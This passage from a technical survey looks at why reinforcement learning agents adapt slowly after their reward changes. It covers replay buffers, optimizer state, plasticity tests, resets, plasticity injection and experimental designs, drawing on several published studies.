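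An agent that relies on noticing unexpected rewards might fail if rewards are noisy, so Alver and colleagues designed two harder versions of the test. LoCA1 adds random noise to every reward, including the zeros. LoCA2 also adds a 20% chance of slipping in the zone around T1 in Phase 2, so the reward is no longer the only thing that changes. The results followed the same pattern in both. However, the drop in reward from 4 to 1 is at least four times the noise's standard deviation, so the change is still easy to detect. A smaller change, or a reward that is rarely collected, would be a more demanding test.

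### What to do with the buffer at the switch

Keeping the replay buffer is the right choice for testing how an agent would cope with an unannounced change in reward, but a poor one for testing plasticity, because old data can slow learning in a way that looks like lost plasticity. The fresh agent starts with an empty buffer, so the old agent has worse data as well as older weights. To test the effect of the data, the designer can train a second fresh agent that starts with a copy of the old agent's buffer. If it adapts as slowly as the old agent, the data alone are enough to explain the delay.

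A smaller buffer shortens the influence of the old reward. But a buffer that is small from the beginning also affects training before the change, and the agent may never become good at the old task. Shrinking it when the reward changes avoids this. The remaining transitions all have old rewards, but new ones soon replace them. A smaller buffer also holds less varied data, so the network may forget places the agent hasn't visited recently. This forgetting looks like poor fit, and a designer could mistake it for lost plasticity unless the fresh agent has an equally small buffer.

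Emptying the buffer gives both agents the same starting point, which makes it the simplest choice for a plasticity test. But continuing to train at the full rate on only a few hundred new transitions can damage the agent. Nikishin and colleagues did lasting harm to a SAC agent by overtraining it on its first 100 transitions. A retrained agent damaged this way would have lost plasticity because of the designer's intervention rather than its long training on the old reward. The designer can prevent this by pausing updates until the buffer has partly refilled. Luo's DQN, for example, waits for 1,000 interactions at the start of training before its first update. Emptying the buffer can also hide a mild loss of plasticity for a while, since a few thousand new transitions may be easier to fit than a million varied ones.

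Relabeling means recalculating every stored reward with the new reward function. It works for a pure reward change because the stored states and actions are still correct. The designer must be able to tell what happened in each transition, so it helps to log events such as pickups from the start. Relabeling immediately gives the agent up to a million correct examples, which could hide a loss of plasticity by making up for slower learning. Giving the fresh agent the same relabeled buffer removes this advantage. Neither Luo nor the LoCA studies tested relabeling, and the closest they come is the blanked rewards in local forgetting.

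Relabeling can't supply experience that the old agent never had. If the agent rarely touched red objects, few of the million transitions will include the new reward for touching them. If the goal has moved to a corner the agent never visited, no transition will include the reward for reaching it.

Even with a buffer free of old rewards, the old reward influences learning for a while, because each target includes the network's estimate of the next state's value. Those estimates are still based on the old reward and have to be corrected step by step. An experiment limited to two conditions should keep the buffer in one and empty it in the other. The difference in adaptation time shows how much of the delay came from stored data.

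### What to do with the optimizer

The optimizer, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes, also has a memory. Adam, the most common one, keeps two running averages for each weight. One tracks the gradient (the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error) and the other tracks its square. Adam then changes the weight by

learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

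With Adam's usual settings, the average gradient mostly reflects the last ten or so updates, and the average squared gradient the last thousand. If a change in reward suddenly changes the size of the gradients, the first average adjusts much sooner than the second. When a weight's gradient has been steady, its updates are about as large as the learning rate. If the gradient then becomes 100 times larger, the updates grow to about 6.6 times the learning rate within a dozen steps. If it becomes 100 times smaller, they shrink to less than 2% of the learning rate and take about 8,000 steps to get back to half of it.

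Updates that are too small make a healthy network learn slowly, and updates that are too large can damage it just after the reward changes. Either problem can be mistaken for the effect of long training. Luo lists the optimizer's averages among the places where an agent's history persists but did not test resetting them.

Resetting both of Adam's averages to zero gives the old agent the same optimizer state as the fresh one, which a test of the network's weights requires. But Adam's first update after a reset moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, even when the gradient is small. This can disrupt the old behavior and make unlearning look faster than it would otherwise be. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first few hundred updates reduces the disruption, and the fresh agent needs the same schedule to keep the comparison fair. To measure how an agent would adapt without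 intervention, the designer should keep the averages, because a reset would hide any delay they cause.

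## Testing whether the network itself is the obstacle

A high score on the old reward does not rule out loss of plasticity. A network that can barely change its outputs keeps producing the old actions, so loss of plasticity can cause the old behavior to persist as well as cause poor fit. To identify the cause, the designer has to test the network separately from the agent's behavior and its data. The most direct test takes place before the reward changes, while the agent is still good at the old task.

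### Measuring plasticity before the change

The designer copies the agent's network, trains the copy on new targets for a fixed number of updates, and compares its remaining error with that of a fresh network. Lyle and colleagues did this in 2023 with small DQN agents. Every 5,000 steps they paused training, trained a copy for 2,000 steps on made-up targets and recorded its error. They did this for ten sets of targets, then resumed training the agent from its saved weights. The inputs came from the replay buffer, and the targets were

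target for input x = a + sin(100,000 × f(x))

where f is a randomly initialized network. The large multiplier makes the sine swing so fast that similar inputs get unrelated targets, so knowing the game doesn't help. The offset a is the tested network's own average prediction. A trained network's predictions have usually drifted away from zero, and without the offset it would spend part of its budget just shifting their average.

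A network that learns only the average of these targets has a squared error of about 0.5. If, for example, a fresh network reached 0.05 and the copy of the old network reached 0.20, the loss of plasticity would be 0.15. Both networks need the same optimizer settings and reset optimizer averages, or the result will reflect differences in the optimizers as well as in the weights.

The designer should keep the whole error curve, because a gap at 2,000 updates might close by 10,000. In an example from Lyle and colleagues, later copies reduced their error more slowly but did not get stuck at a higher level. An agent that updates once every four steps makes 250,000 updates in a million steps, so a gap that closes by 10,000 might hardly delay its retraining.

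Random targets are also usually much less smooth than the values an agent has to learn after a reward change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* includes a test with more realistic targets. The researchers saved an agent's policy every 10 million frames while it learned the Atari game Up n Down. For each saved policy, they sampled game states and calculated the returns that followed. A network trained to predict these returns for one policy after another took longer and longer to reduce its error, while newly initialized networks could fit each policy's returns.

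In that test, both the states and the returns changed from one policy to the next. A designer can adapt it to a pure reward change by letting the old maze agent play with extra random actions, so that it picks up objects of both colors. The designer then calculates the return from each state under the new reward, and trains a copy of the old network and a fresh network to predict those returns from the same data. Neither network chooses the data, so exploration can't affect the result. Testing both networks on mazes left out of training shows whether the old one also generalizes worse, which random targets can't show.

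If the copy keeps up with the fresh network, the weights are probably not the main obstacle. They could still cause some trouble during retraining, when the targets move as the agent's value estimates change. For an agent such as SAC, the designer has to test the policy and value networks separately.

### What indirect indicators can and cannot show

Many studies track properties of the network that are supposed to go with plasticity loss. Four are common:

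- The share of dormant neurons, usually counted as units whose average activation is below a small fraction of their layer's average.
- The weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights.
- The feature rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the last hidden layer's outputs vary across inputs.
- The curvature of the loss, or how quickly the slope of the error changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, an ordinary update can overshoot and increase the error.

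Lyle and colleagues tested whether such properties explain plasticity loss. They trained 128 DQN agents on tasks in which the agent sees an image and usually earns a reward for choosing the action that matches the image's class. The tasks differed in their images, their labels and how often they gave a reward. They reasoned that if a property causes plasticity loss, the two should be related in the same direction in every task.

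No property they tested met that standard. Larger weights correlated with more plasticity loss on small photographs but slightly less on handwritten digits. The correlation for the rank of the weight matrices also changed sign between the two kinds of image, and the correlations for feature rank and the number of inactive units changed sign with the structure of the reward. Most of the correlations were weak.

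These reversals rule out each property as the single explanation, but any of them may still impair learning in particular cases. In another experiment from the same study, a network memorized random labels for digits and then received new ones. The Adam optimizer's default settings produced updates so large that most of the units stopped responding, and the network could no longer learn a task that a fresh network could solve. Changing two of Adam's settings prevented this.

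Lyle and colleagues favor curvature as an explanation. They started two networks from the same weights and moved them by steps of equal size, one by gradient descent on changing targets and the other in random directions. The sharpest curvature grew much faster under gradient descent, and updates for some inputs began to conflict with updates for others, so the direction of the updates mattered, not only how far the weights moved. But curvature was not among the four properties in the sign test, so the evidence for it is different in kind.

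A network can have a high feature rank and still be unable to learn. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* for a small network with n inputs. The target is +1 for one input, −1 for another and 0 for the rest. The network's output weights are zero, and its hidden layer responds identically to the two inputs with nonzero targets. With 100 inputs, the effective rank of the features is 98, which looks healthy, but every update is zero, so the error never falls at any learning rate. With high probability, a wide enough random network removes almost all of the error in one step.

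The construction is deliberately artificial and involves no reward, but the old maze network may likewise no longer distinguish red objects from floor. If so, a high rank across all other inputs wouldn't help it value red. Ranks depend only on the inputs and the weights, so they can't show whether the network can learn a particular new target.

Wang and colleagues propose a measure called optimization readiness, which multiplies the strength of the gradient on the new task by its consistency across batches. On two supervised benchmarks, it ranked saved networks by their later improvement more reliably than earlier indicators. Wang and colleagues did not test it on agents, but a designer could calculate it from returns under the new reward.

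Counts of dormant neurons can also mislead, because they are based on activations. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, found that activations are a poor guide to which neurons are still learning in networks with parallel branches, normalization layers or activation functions that don't cut off at zero. When they used activations to choose which units to reset in an agent controlling a simulated dog, the method missed many units that barely received a learning signal and reset many that were still learning well.

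Their alternative counts a unit as inactive if its gradient is small compared with the average in its layer. Resetting these units improved performance in several kinds of network. However, both counts are relative to the layer's average, so if all units in a layer weaken equally, neither count will identify any as inactive. The gradient also depends on the current targets, so a designer interested in a reward change should calculate it with the new reward.

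### Shuffled inputs and new mazes

Juliani and Ash measured plasticity loss by an agent's score instead of a separate test on a copy. They trained PPO agents for ten rounds, with 100 mazes in the first round and five seeds per condition. One agent kept its weights from round to round, and another started every round with new weights. Between rounds, the researchers made one of three changes:

- They shuffled the squares in the agent's input, in the same way for every maze in the round.
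- They replaced the mazes with 100 new ones.
- They added 100 new mazes to the existing ones.

None of these is a reward change, since the jewels kept their values throughout.

After shuffling, the agent with old weights did worse than the one with new weights on both training mazes (p = 0.04) and unfamiliar ones (p = 0.02). When the researchers replaced the mazes, the agent with old weights also declined over the rounds, but its final score was not significantly different from that of the agent with new weights (p = 0.47 on training mazes). When they added mazes, it did slightly better than the agent with new weights on training mazes and slightly worse on unfamiliar ones, but neither difference was significant. With five seeds, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, so the nonsignificant results for replaced and added mazes don't show that plasticity was intact.

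Shuffling is also a poor substitute for a reward change. It scrambles what the agent sees, which makes the old policy's choices mostly meaningless, so the agent can't competently pursue its old objective even if its preferences haven't changed. After a color swap, by contrast, the agent can still see blue objects and keep collecting them.

Several remedies brought scores on the shuffled training mazes close to those of the agent with new weights. One penalizes large weights, and another penalizes weights for moving away from their initial values. A third, called shrink and perturb, scales the weights down and adds a small amount of random initial weights, either between rounds or after every update. Layer normalization also worked on these mazes. Changing the activation function, resetting the final layer and plasticity injection failed. Across all three shifts, layer normalization combined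 with shrink and perturb after every update worked best.

If applying these remedies after a reward change speeds up adaptation, that doesn't prove the agent had lost plasticity. Pulling the weights toward their initial values also weakens what the agent has already learned, including its preference for blue, and it might adapt faster only for that reason.

Juliani and Ash also looked for indicators that predicted the scores. Individually, large weights and many dead units were both associated with a decline. In a statistical model with five indicators, weight size still predicted the change in score on training mazes, while dead units predicted it only on unfamiliar mazes. The model also included the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are. Entropy's relation to the training score was not significant (p = 0.08), so the experiment gives no clear evidence that overconfident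 policies caused the decline, but with only 27 data points it doesn't rule that out.

### Why a reset proves little

Resetting all of the agent's weights when the reward changes also deletes the old policy. If the agent then learns quickly, this doesn't prove that the old network was impaired, because removing the old policy could also explain the result.

The two-action calculation for policy gradient shows how misleading this can be. The agent trained for 10,000 updates has no network that could have lost plasticity, and policy saturation alone causes its delay. Resetting its two logits would still remove the entire delay.

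If the designer also empties the buffer and resets the optimizer, the reset agent is equivalent to a fresh agent, so its score adds nothing to the comparison the designer has already made. Resetting only the final layer also confounds the test, because that layer turns the network's features into values or action probabilities, and replacing it discards the old preferences. Any reset that changes the agent's outputs also makes it try different actions, so it may discover the new reward by accident.

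Resets also have a practical drawback, since the agent performs badly until it has relearned the task. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) avoids this drop by using two networks. One acts while the other learns from the same replay buffer. At regular intervals they swap roles and the network that was acting is reset, so a newly reset network never controls the agent.

They tested this with SAC on four simulated control tasks, with one or four updates per step and ten seeds. Averaged over training, their method scored about 38% higher than ordinary SAC and 12% higher than SAC with standard resets. It had the best score in seven of the eight combinations of task and update rate. A version whose two networks together were no larger than one SAC network performed almost as well, so extra size doesn't explain the gain.

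The tasks never changed, so these results don't show how well the method works after the reward changes. If the buffer still held old rewards, the background network would learn the old objective from them. If the designer emptied the buffer at the switch, the background network would learn only from the acting network's new experience. That could be a useful diagnostic, because if the background network learns the value of red from data that the acting network fails to learn from, the problem is probably in the acting network's weights. But if the acting network never touches red, neither network can learn anything about it.

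### Adding new weights without changing the outputs

Plasticity injection avoids the main flaw of a reset. It gives the agent new weights to learn with but leaves its current behavior as it was. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* divides the network into an encoder, made up of the early layers, and a head, made up of the last ones. The designer freezes the old head and adds two identical copies of a newly initialized head, one trainable and one frozen:

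output = old head (frozen) + new head (trained) − copy of new head (frozen)

At first the two copies of the new head cancel. Suppose the old head outputs a value of 1.0 for a blue object and both copies output 0.3. The total is 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.0, the same as before. If blue objects then stop giving reward, training can lower the trainable copy's output to −0.7, which brings the total to 1.0 − 0.7 − 0.3 = 0. The encoder continues to learn throughout, and the number of trainable weights stays the same.

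Since the agent starts with the same outputs, it initially acts and explores as it would have without the new weights. If it then improves faster, the most likely reason is that it can learn better. Injection is therefore a cleaner test than a reset, especially after a reward change, because it leaves in place the agent's old preferences, which might be the cause of the delay.

The researchers injected new weights into Double DQN agents (a variant of DQN) on 57 Atari games, with three seeds per game. In Phoenix, the ordinary agent had stopped improving, and injection doubled its final score. In Space Invaders, the injected agent improved faster late in training, which suggests a milder loss of plasticity. In Robotank, where the ordinary agent was still learning normally, injection made little difference.

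The Assault agent had also stopped improving, but injection did not help. The researchers found that at a score of around 2,800, the game enters a new phase that requires an action the agent had not needed before, and injecting new weights doesn't make an agent try that action. A reward change can create the same problem when picking up red goes from useless to necessary.

Varying the time of injection can also help show when plasticity loss starts to affect performance. Phoenix agents benefited from early injection, and the researchers infer that they had lost plasticity by about 25 million frames. In Space Invaders, injecting after 25, 50 or 100 million frames gave similar final scores, so the loss may not have mattered until around 100 million. Across all the games, injection raised the combined score by 20% compared with other methods applied partway through training. Resets, shrink and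 perturb, and widening the network did not significantly change the baseline score.

The researchers consider restored plasticity the best interpretation of an improvement after injection, but not a proven one. The injected network has the same number of trainable weights as the original, but it can represent more because the frozen old head still contributes to the output. An improvement might come from that extra capacity instead.

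After a reward change, an injected agent's new head has to learn the difference between the new values and the old ones, whereas a fresh agent only has to learn the new values. The injected agent could therefore learn more slowly than a fresh one even if its plasticity were fully restored. To measure this effect, the designer can also inject weights into an agent that learned the old task recently and still passes the plasticity test.

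The failure of injection in Juliani and Ash's mazes probably has a simpler explanation. They applied it only to the final layer, which just multiplies the features h by a matrix of weights. The output after injection is then

W(old)h + W(new)h − W(copy)h = [W(old) + W(new) − W(copy)]h

The expression in brackets is a single matrix, so with plain gradient descent, training W(new) changes that matrix exactly as ordinary training would change the old layer. Such an injection gives the network no new capacity to learn. It could even do harm if error signals reach the earlier layers only through the random new weights, which might be why the injected agents did worse than untreated ones. In the Atari experiments, the new head had two layers with a nonlinear step between them. A designer should do the same, though impaired early layers can still invalidate the test.

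### Switching a robot from forward to backward

*Reward Inflation*, published in October 2026, reports an experiment on plasticity in which the reward changes. SAC agents trained for a million steps to make the simulated runner HalfCheetah move forward, and then the reward switched to favor moving backward. Eight seeds used ordinary rewards, and another eight used rewards that grew by 2% every 100,000 steps. The paper proposes this growth as a way to keep gradients strong and prevent units from going dormant.

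Agents with growing rewards recovered faster in the first 200,000 steps after the switch, but later the two groups scored about the same. The area under the learning curve over the whole period after the switch was significantly larger with growing rewards (p = 0.044). According to the paper, the experiment does not establish that having fewer dormant units caused the difference.

Its other results cast doubt on that cause. In separate runs where HalfCheetah only ran forward, 38.1% of units ended up dormant with 2% growth and 40.1% without it. A method that resets dormant units reduced the share to 12.4%. Yet across eight tasks, the methods that reduced dormancy most did not consistently improve scores.

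Stored data could also explain the faster recovery. After a million steps of 2% growth, new rewards are about 1.22 times their original size, while the average reward collected so far is about 1.11 times. The paper does not state whether the agents kept their replay buffers at the switch. If they did, each backward reward would count about 10% more than the average stored forward reward, so the agents could adapt a little sooner without any difference in plasticity.

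The experiment did not include a fresh agent trained only to run backward, so it is unclear whether either group was slow. The paper also does not use the returns to distinguish persistence from poor fit, although the new return alone would be enough to do so in this task.

### A design that separates policy, data and network

The designer can separate the three causes by changing one at a time. Take a DQN agent that has trained for a long time on blue objects. Just before the swap to red, the designer prepares three versions of it:

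- The original keeps its weights.
- The imitator is a fresh network trained to reproduce the original's value estimates, so it behaves the same but has not been through the long training.
- The injected version is the original with new weights in its last two layers.

Maheshwari and colleagues mention a similar earlier method by Igl and colleagues, who transferred a trained policy to a new network to restore its ability to learn. If the agent has a policy network, the imitator has to match the original's probabilities for all actions, not just the best one. Otherwise it may find red sooner because it is less confident than the original.

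Each of the three versions trains on the new reward twice, once with its old replay buffer and once with an empty one, making six conditions. All six start with reset optimizer averages, and those with empty buffers collect some new data before their first update. The six are compared with a fresh agent that also starts with an empty buffer.

Before switching to the new reward, the designer should check that all three versions score about the same on the old one. The imitator must also pass the plasticity test, because learning to imitate could have reduced its plasticity.

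The table gives invented adaptation times, in thousands of steps, for four hypothetical agents with different obstacles. A fresh agent takes 400 thousand steps. Only the agents hindered by their stored data have large buffers.

| Version | Buffer | Policy | Data | Network | Data and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Kept | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,450 | 1,900 |
| Original | Emptied | 1,450 | 450 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
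| Imitator | Kept | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Imitator | Emptied | 1,450 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Injected | Kept | 1,500 | 1,050 | 550 | 1,050 |
| Injected | Emptied | 1,450 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

If stored data are the obstacle, emptying the buffer speeds up all three versions about equally. If the network is the obstacle, the imitator and the injected version are fast with either buffer, and only the original is slow. If both are obstacles, the original stays slow even with an empty buffer, and the imitator stays fairly slow until the designer empties its buffer.

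If the policy is the obstacle, all six versions will adapt slowly, because they begin with the same behavior. Slow adaptation in all six doesn't prove that the policy is the cause, since they also share their value estimates and any decay in the learning rate from training. The designer can check by rerunning the original version with more random actions after the swap. If it then adapts quickly, it had been trying red too rarely.

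Results from the original alone can't distinguish a policy problem from a network problem. With its buffer emptied, the original takes 1,450 in one case and 1,400 in the other. Its behavior might not help either. After 500,000 steps, it could still be collecting blue and hardly any red in both cases, with N = 0.1 and O = 0.9. The imitator would have the same scores if the policy were the problem, but about N = 0.9 and O = 0.1 if the network were.

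If the imitator learns the new reward quickly but the injected version learns it slowly, the problem may be in the early layers, which injection doesn't replace, or in the difficulty of canceling the old predictions. If the injected version learns faster, the imitator may never have learned to recognize red objects, because it was trained only on the old value estimates. Training a copy of the imitator on returns from the new reward would help test this explanation.

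Each seed needs its own long-trained agent, because ten copies of one old agent would show only how that agent behaves. All six conditions for a seed can branch from the same agent, so ten seeds require ten long training runs rather than sixty. Comparing conditions within each seed also removes much of the variation between agents. If computing time allows only three retraining conditions, the best choices are the original with each buffer and the imitator with an empty one. A PPO agent has no replay buffer, so it needs only three conditions.

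## How adaptation time depends on prior training length

Two agents with ten million steps of training can differ in how long they trained on one reward before the latest change, and in how many changes they had already been through. For example, one may have spent all ten million steps collecting blue objects, while the other switched between blue and red every million steps.

A long phase on one reward could affect an agent differently from repeated reward changes. The long phase can make the policy more confident and fill the buffer with old data. Repeated changes force the network to keep overwriting its predictions, which is when Lyle, Zheng and colleagues found plasticity loss most reliably. But an agent that has earned reward from both colors has also had an incentive to keep telling them apart.

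Few published experiments vary the length of a single training phase, and none of those measured plasticity. Experiments with repeated changes give better evidence of plasticity loss, but most of them change the game or the physics along with the reward.

### Testing one agent at several ages

To measure the effect of a single phase, the designer trains an agent on blue for as long as the budget allows and saves checkpoints, for example after 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 million steps. Each checkpoint should include everything needed to resume training: the weights, the optimizer's averages, the buffer, and the current learning rate and exploration settings. The designer then starts a separate run from each checkpoint, swaps the reward, and trains every run for the same number of steps.

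The result is a plot of adaptation time against age, with the fresh agent's time as a horizontal line. Earlier training helped the agents below this line, while those above it would have learned faster by starting over. Adaptation time can rise with age and still stay below the line. Suppose a fresh agent takes 400,000 steps, an agent with a million steps of training takes 250,000, and one with eight million takes 350,000. The extra seven million steps made retraining slower, but the oldest agent still gains more from its ability to get around walls than it loses.

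Some runs may never reach the threshold. The designer should record their adaptation times as longer than the retraining budget and report medians, because leaving these runs out would make the oldest agents appear to adapt faster than they do. Six checkpoints from one training run are not six independent samples, because they share a history.

### What else changes with age

An older agent differs from a younger one in several ways that have nothing to do with its network's ability to learn.

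| What changes | Effect on the comparison | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Skill on the old reward | A young agent has little to unlearn and little skill to reuse | Compare checkpoints whose old-reward score has leveled off |
| Learning rate | On a decaying schedule, older agents make smaller updates | Start every run, including the fresh agent's, at the same rate |
| Exploration | Older agents may take fewer random actions | Use the same exploration rate in every run after the change |
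| Replay buffer | Older agents may hold more data with the old reward | Empty it, or leave every agent the same number of old transitions |

The buffer can produce a curve that looks just like gradual plasticity loss. Suppose it has room for a million transitions. An agent that changes reward after 100,000 steps has 100,000 old transitions, and new ones outnumber them after another 100,000 steps. An agent that changes after 400,000 steps needs 400,000 more. In general,

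steps until old data are a minority = the smaller of the agent's age and half the buffer's capacity

Adaptation time could therefore rise until the age of 500,000 steps and then level off, even if the network stayed perfectly healthy.

Waiting until each agent reaches a set score before changing its reward would control for skill, but some agents may never reach that score. *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, the study of robots that start on a simpler reward, tested several rules for triggering the change automatically. Two rules with fixed thresholds never triggered it in a fish-swimming task. Dropping such runs would leave only the faster learners. Changing the reward at fixed ages avoids this problem, provided the designer also reports the old-reward score at each age.

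Exploration is harder to hold fixed with algorithms like PPO, where the agent learns how random its actions should be. Making old and young policies equally random would remove the confound, but also one possible cause of slow adaptation. It helps to run each checkpoint twice, once as saved and once with its randomness set to a common level. The difference between the two runs shows how much of the effect of age comes from overconfidence.

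### A habit that grows with training

The experiment that varies the length of a phase most finely comes from a model of habits. After long training, animals are slower to give up an action that no longer affects their reward. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, reproduced this with an agent made of two small networks. A control network chooses the actions, while a default network learns to imitate it and has to stay simple. The control network is trained to maximize

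reward − α × (divergence of the control policy from the default policy)

where α is 0.1 and the divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

In the first phase, which lasted between 100 and 2,000 trials, pressing a lever had a 50% chance of giving a reward of 1, and the alternative, called leisure, always gave 0.1. Then pressing stopped giving any reward for 750 trials, while leisure still gave 0.1. The longer the first phase was, the more likely the agent was to press the lever at the end of the 750 trials. Removing the default network weakened this effect.

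The formula shows why. For a single choice with known average rewards, the best control policy satisfies

log-odds of pressing = default's log-odds + (reward for pressing − reward for leisure) / α

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of pressing divided by the probability of not pressing. After the change, the last term is (0 − 0.1) / 0.1 = −1. If the default network presses half the time, the best control policy presses 27% of the time. If the default presses 99% of the time, the best control policy still presses 97% of the time, although pressing now earns nothing.

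A longer first phase gives the default network more time to become this extreme. During that phase the last term is (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 4, so the control network can move another 4 units toward pressing each time the default network catches up with it. After the change, the control network moves back only 1 unit each time. In this idealized version, undoing the habit takes four times as many rounds of catching up as forming it. In practice, gradual learning and the requirement that the default network stay simple would limit this.

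A stronger new reward should break the habit sooner. Moskovitz and colleagues also describe a version in which leisure gives an average reward of 0.6 after the change. The last term is then −6, and the best control policy presses only about 20% of the time, even when the default policy presses 99% of the time.

The agent was built to model habits and, unlike most reinforcement learning agents, is penalized for departing from a slowly learned default. Moskovitz and colleagues also measured pressing only once, after the 750 trials, so the result is not an adaptation time. An agent that was still improving could have the same score as one that had stopped. The experiment does show that persistence can grow with training length without any damage to the network's ability to learn. The same is true of policy gradient with a constant learning rate, which in the two-action case needs more than n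 updates to undo n updates.

### Changing a robot's reward early or late

In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, the timing of the reward change made little difference once the robot had learned its first skill. SAC agents trained on a task reward alone before a penalty for undesirable movement, such as large actions, was phased in over 100,000 steps. The phase-in began after 250,000, 500,000 or 1,000,000 steps of a two-million-step run. The comparison covered five tasks, with three seeds each.

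Agents that switched to the full reward at 500,000 or 1,000,000 steps ended with similar scores. Those that switched at 250,000 steps scored lower, but still higher than agents trained on the full reward from the start. The paper concludes that the first phase must be long enough for the agent to learn the task, but that beyond this point the exact timing of the switch matters little.

These scores are averages over the last 50,000 steps of training, so two agents could have the same score even if their adaptation times differed greatly. One might have adapted in 100,000 steps and the other in 600,000. The agents whose rewards changed last had the fewest steps left to adapt, so a severe slowdown is unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

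Adaptation is also easy in this experiment because the new reward includes the old one, and the buffer stores the two parts of the reward separately, so the agent can recalculate past rewards whenever the weighting changes. In a test on two tasks, with two seeds, resetting the network's weights at the change made training temporarily unstable but led to a similar final score. Keeping the old weights therefore made the transition smoother but had no clear lasting benefit or harm.

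The relation between the two rewards matters more in *Knowledge Capture, Adaptation and Composition (KCAC)* (Wang, 2025). A simulated three-fingered robot learned to grasp a block, pick it up, or stack it on another block. It trained with SAC on one of these tasks for a while and then continued on another, with five seeds per condition. The robot and the blocks stayed the same, so almost nothing but the reward changed.

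Wang measures similarity by listing the terms in each task's reward and calculating

similarity = shared terms / √(terms in the first task × terms in the second task)

Picking has four terms, all of which also appear among the six for stacking, so their similarity is 4 / √24, or about 0.8.

| Old task and new task | Similarity | Best training length on the old task | Effect of other lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
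| Grasping, then stacking | 0.4 | 60 episodes | Longer training slowed learning and lowered final success |
| Grasping, then picking | 0.5 | 300 episodes | The shortest training and 360 episodes both gave worse results |
| Picking, then stacking | 0.8 | 1,800 episodes | 1,200 episodes were slightly worse |

The more similar the two tasks were, the longer the agent could usefully train on the first. But for the most similar pair, picking and then stacking, the last 600 episodes of picking saved fewer than 100 episodes of stacking, so they weren't worthwhile.

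The paper attributes the harm from long training on grasping to overfitting. More specifically, agents trained longer on grasping may have learned more thoroughly to hold the block still, because the grasping reward penalizes moving the block from its starting position. Both later tasks require moving it. The similarity formula doesn't capture this conflict because it counts only which terms two rewards share. Scoring the agents on the old reward after the change would have tested this explanation, but the study tracks only success on the new task.

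Even for grasping and stacking, every pretrained agent with the highest learning rate learned faster than one that trained on stacking from the start, though more training on grasping reduced this advantage. After the change, a low learning rate worked best for picking and stacking, and a high rate worked best for the other two pairs. Testing only one learning rate could therefore give a misleading picture of how training length affects adaptation.

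The choice of training tasks mattered as well as the length of training. Training on 300 episodes of grasping and then 900 of picking prepared the robot for stacking about as well as 1,800 episodes of picking alone.

### Many updates on little data

Training length can also be measured in network updates. An agent that makes four updates per environment step reaches a million updates after 250,000 steps. In the extreme case, the "heavy priming" experiment by Nikishin and colleagues, the agent made 100,000 updates on 100 transitions.

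That experiment varies how much an agent trains on a tiny set of early data. It doesn't vary how long the agent interacts with the environment, and the reward never changes. An ordinary agent making one update per step would spread the same 100,000 updates over about 100,000 transitions, many of them collected by a better policy. Heavy priming therefore shows that too many updates on narrow data can do lasting harm, but it doesn't show that training for a long time on one reward does.

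A reward-change experiment could separate the effect of environment steps from the effect of updates by comparing an agent trained for a million steps at one update per step with an agent trained for 250,000 steps at four updates per step. Both make a million updates. If they adapt to the new reward at different speeds, the number of updates can't be the only thing that matters.

Plasticity may also decline unevenly over time. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that the loss was most pronounced early in training. They trained SAC agents for a million steps on three simulated control tasks with noisy observations or actions, using one, four or eight updates per step. At intervals, they added a random offset to each of the network's predictions, trained the network on the results for a fixed number of updates, and calculated

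plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

This test is well suited to comparing checkpoints of different ages because the offsets are always about the same size, so every checkpoint starts with about the same error. In the earlier test by Lyle and colleagues, the targets are centered only on the network's average prediction, so a network whose predictions vary widely starts with a larger error.

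If plasticity also declines early under a reward that later changes, the largest difference may be between a fresh agent and a fairly young one. Training for eight million steps instead of four might then make little further difference. This is a reason to save several checkpoints early and space later ones further apart. But some of the early checkpoints won't have learned the old task yet, so their adaptation times aren't comparable with those of older agents. The designer can still run the plasticity test on every checkpoint.

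The finding comes from million-step runs without a reward change. These runs are too short to reveal problems that begin later, such as the collapse Dohare and colleagues saw in their ant after about 3 million steps. Bordne and Biedenkapp also found that runaway value estimates were a more important cause of failure than gradual plasticity loss in the hardest noisy settings.

### Returning to the same Atari games

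The clearest evidence that adaptation slows with each change comes from Abbas and colleagues, who rotated agents through Atari games. With five games and 20 million frames per visit, Rainbow learned more slowly each time it returned to a game, until it hardly improved at all. Results were similar with ten games. With the usual replay buffer of a million frames, data from the previous game would be gone after about a twentieth of each visit, so old data are unlikely to explain the slowdown.

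When an agent rotated among games, its weights changed during the first half of its tenth visit to Alien by only 20% as much as during the first half of its first visit, although its error was large. The weights of an agent that played only Alien, for the same number of Alien frames, still changed by 75% as much as at the start. This suggests that training on the other games caused most of the decline. But the rotating agent had trained on several times as many frames in total, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the number of game changes from that of the total amount of training.

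In parts of the rotating agent's network, fewer than 1% of the units still produced a nonzero output. To fix this, the researchers used an activation function called CReLU, which passes on both a signal and its negative, so one of the two is almost always active. The agent still forgot each game between visits, but could now relearn it at least as well as on its first visit. Agents that learned a single game from scratch performed similarly with or without CReLU, so its advantage in the rotation came mainly from keeping the network able to learn.

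Abbas and colleagues also varied the length of the visits. Over a billion frames, visits of 10 million frames caused a smaller decline than visits of 20 million, even though the agent changed games more often. With visits of 50 million frames, the agent saw each game only twice and still declined. The number of changes alone therefore doesn't determine how much an agent slows down. Short visits may also hide some of the loss, because the agent has less time to reach a high score on its first visit, which leaves less room for a later decline.

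Similarity also mattered here, but was hard to judge in advance. When the agent rotated through ten versions of Breakout, its performance deteriorated much as it had when rotating through different games. In Freeway, it recovered faster on later visits to a version and exceeded its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, it kept performing well in all versions but one. Each version changed the game's dynamics, so none of these results isolates the effect of changing the reward.

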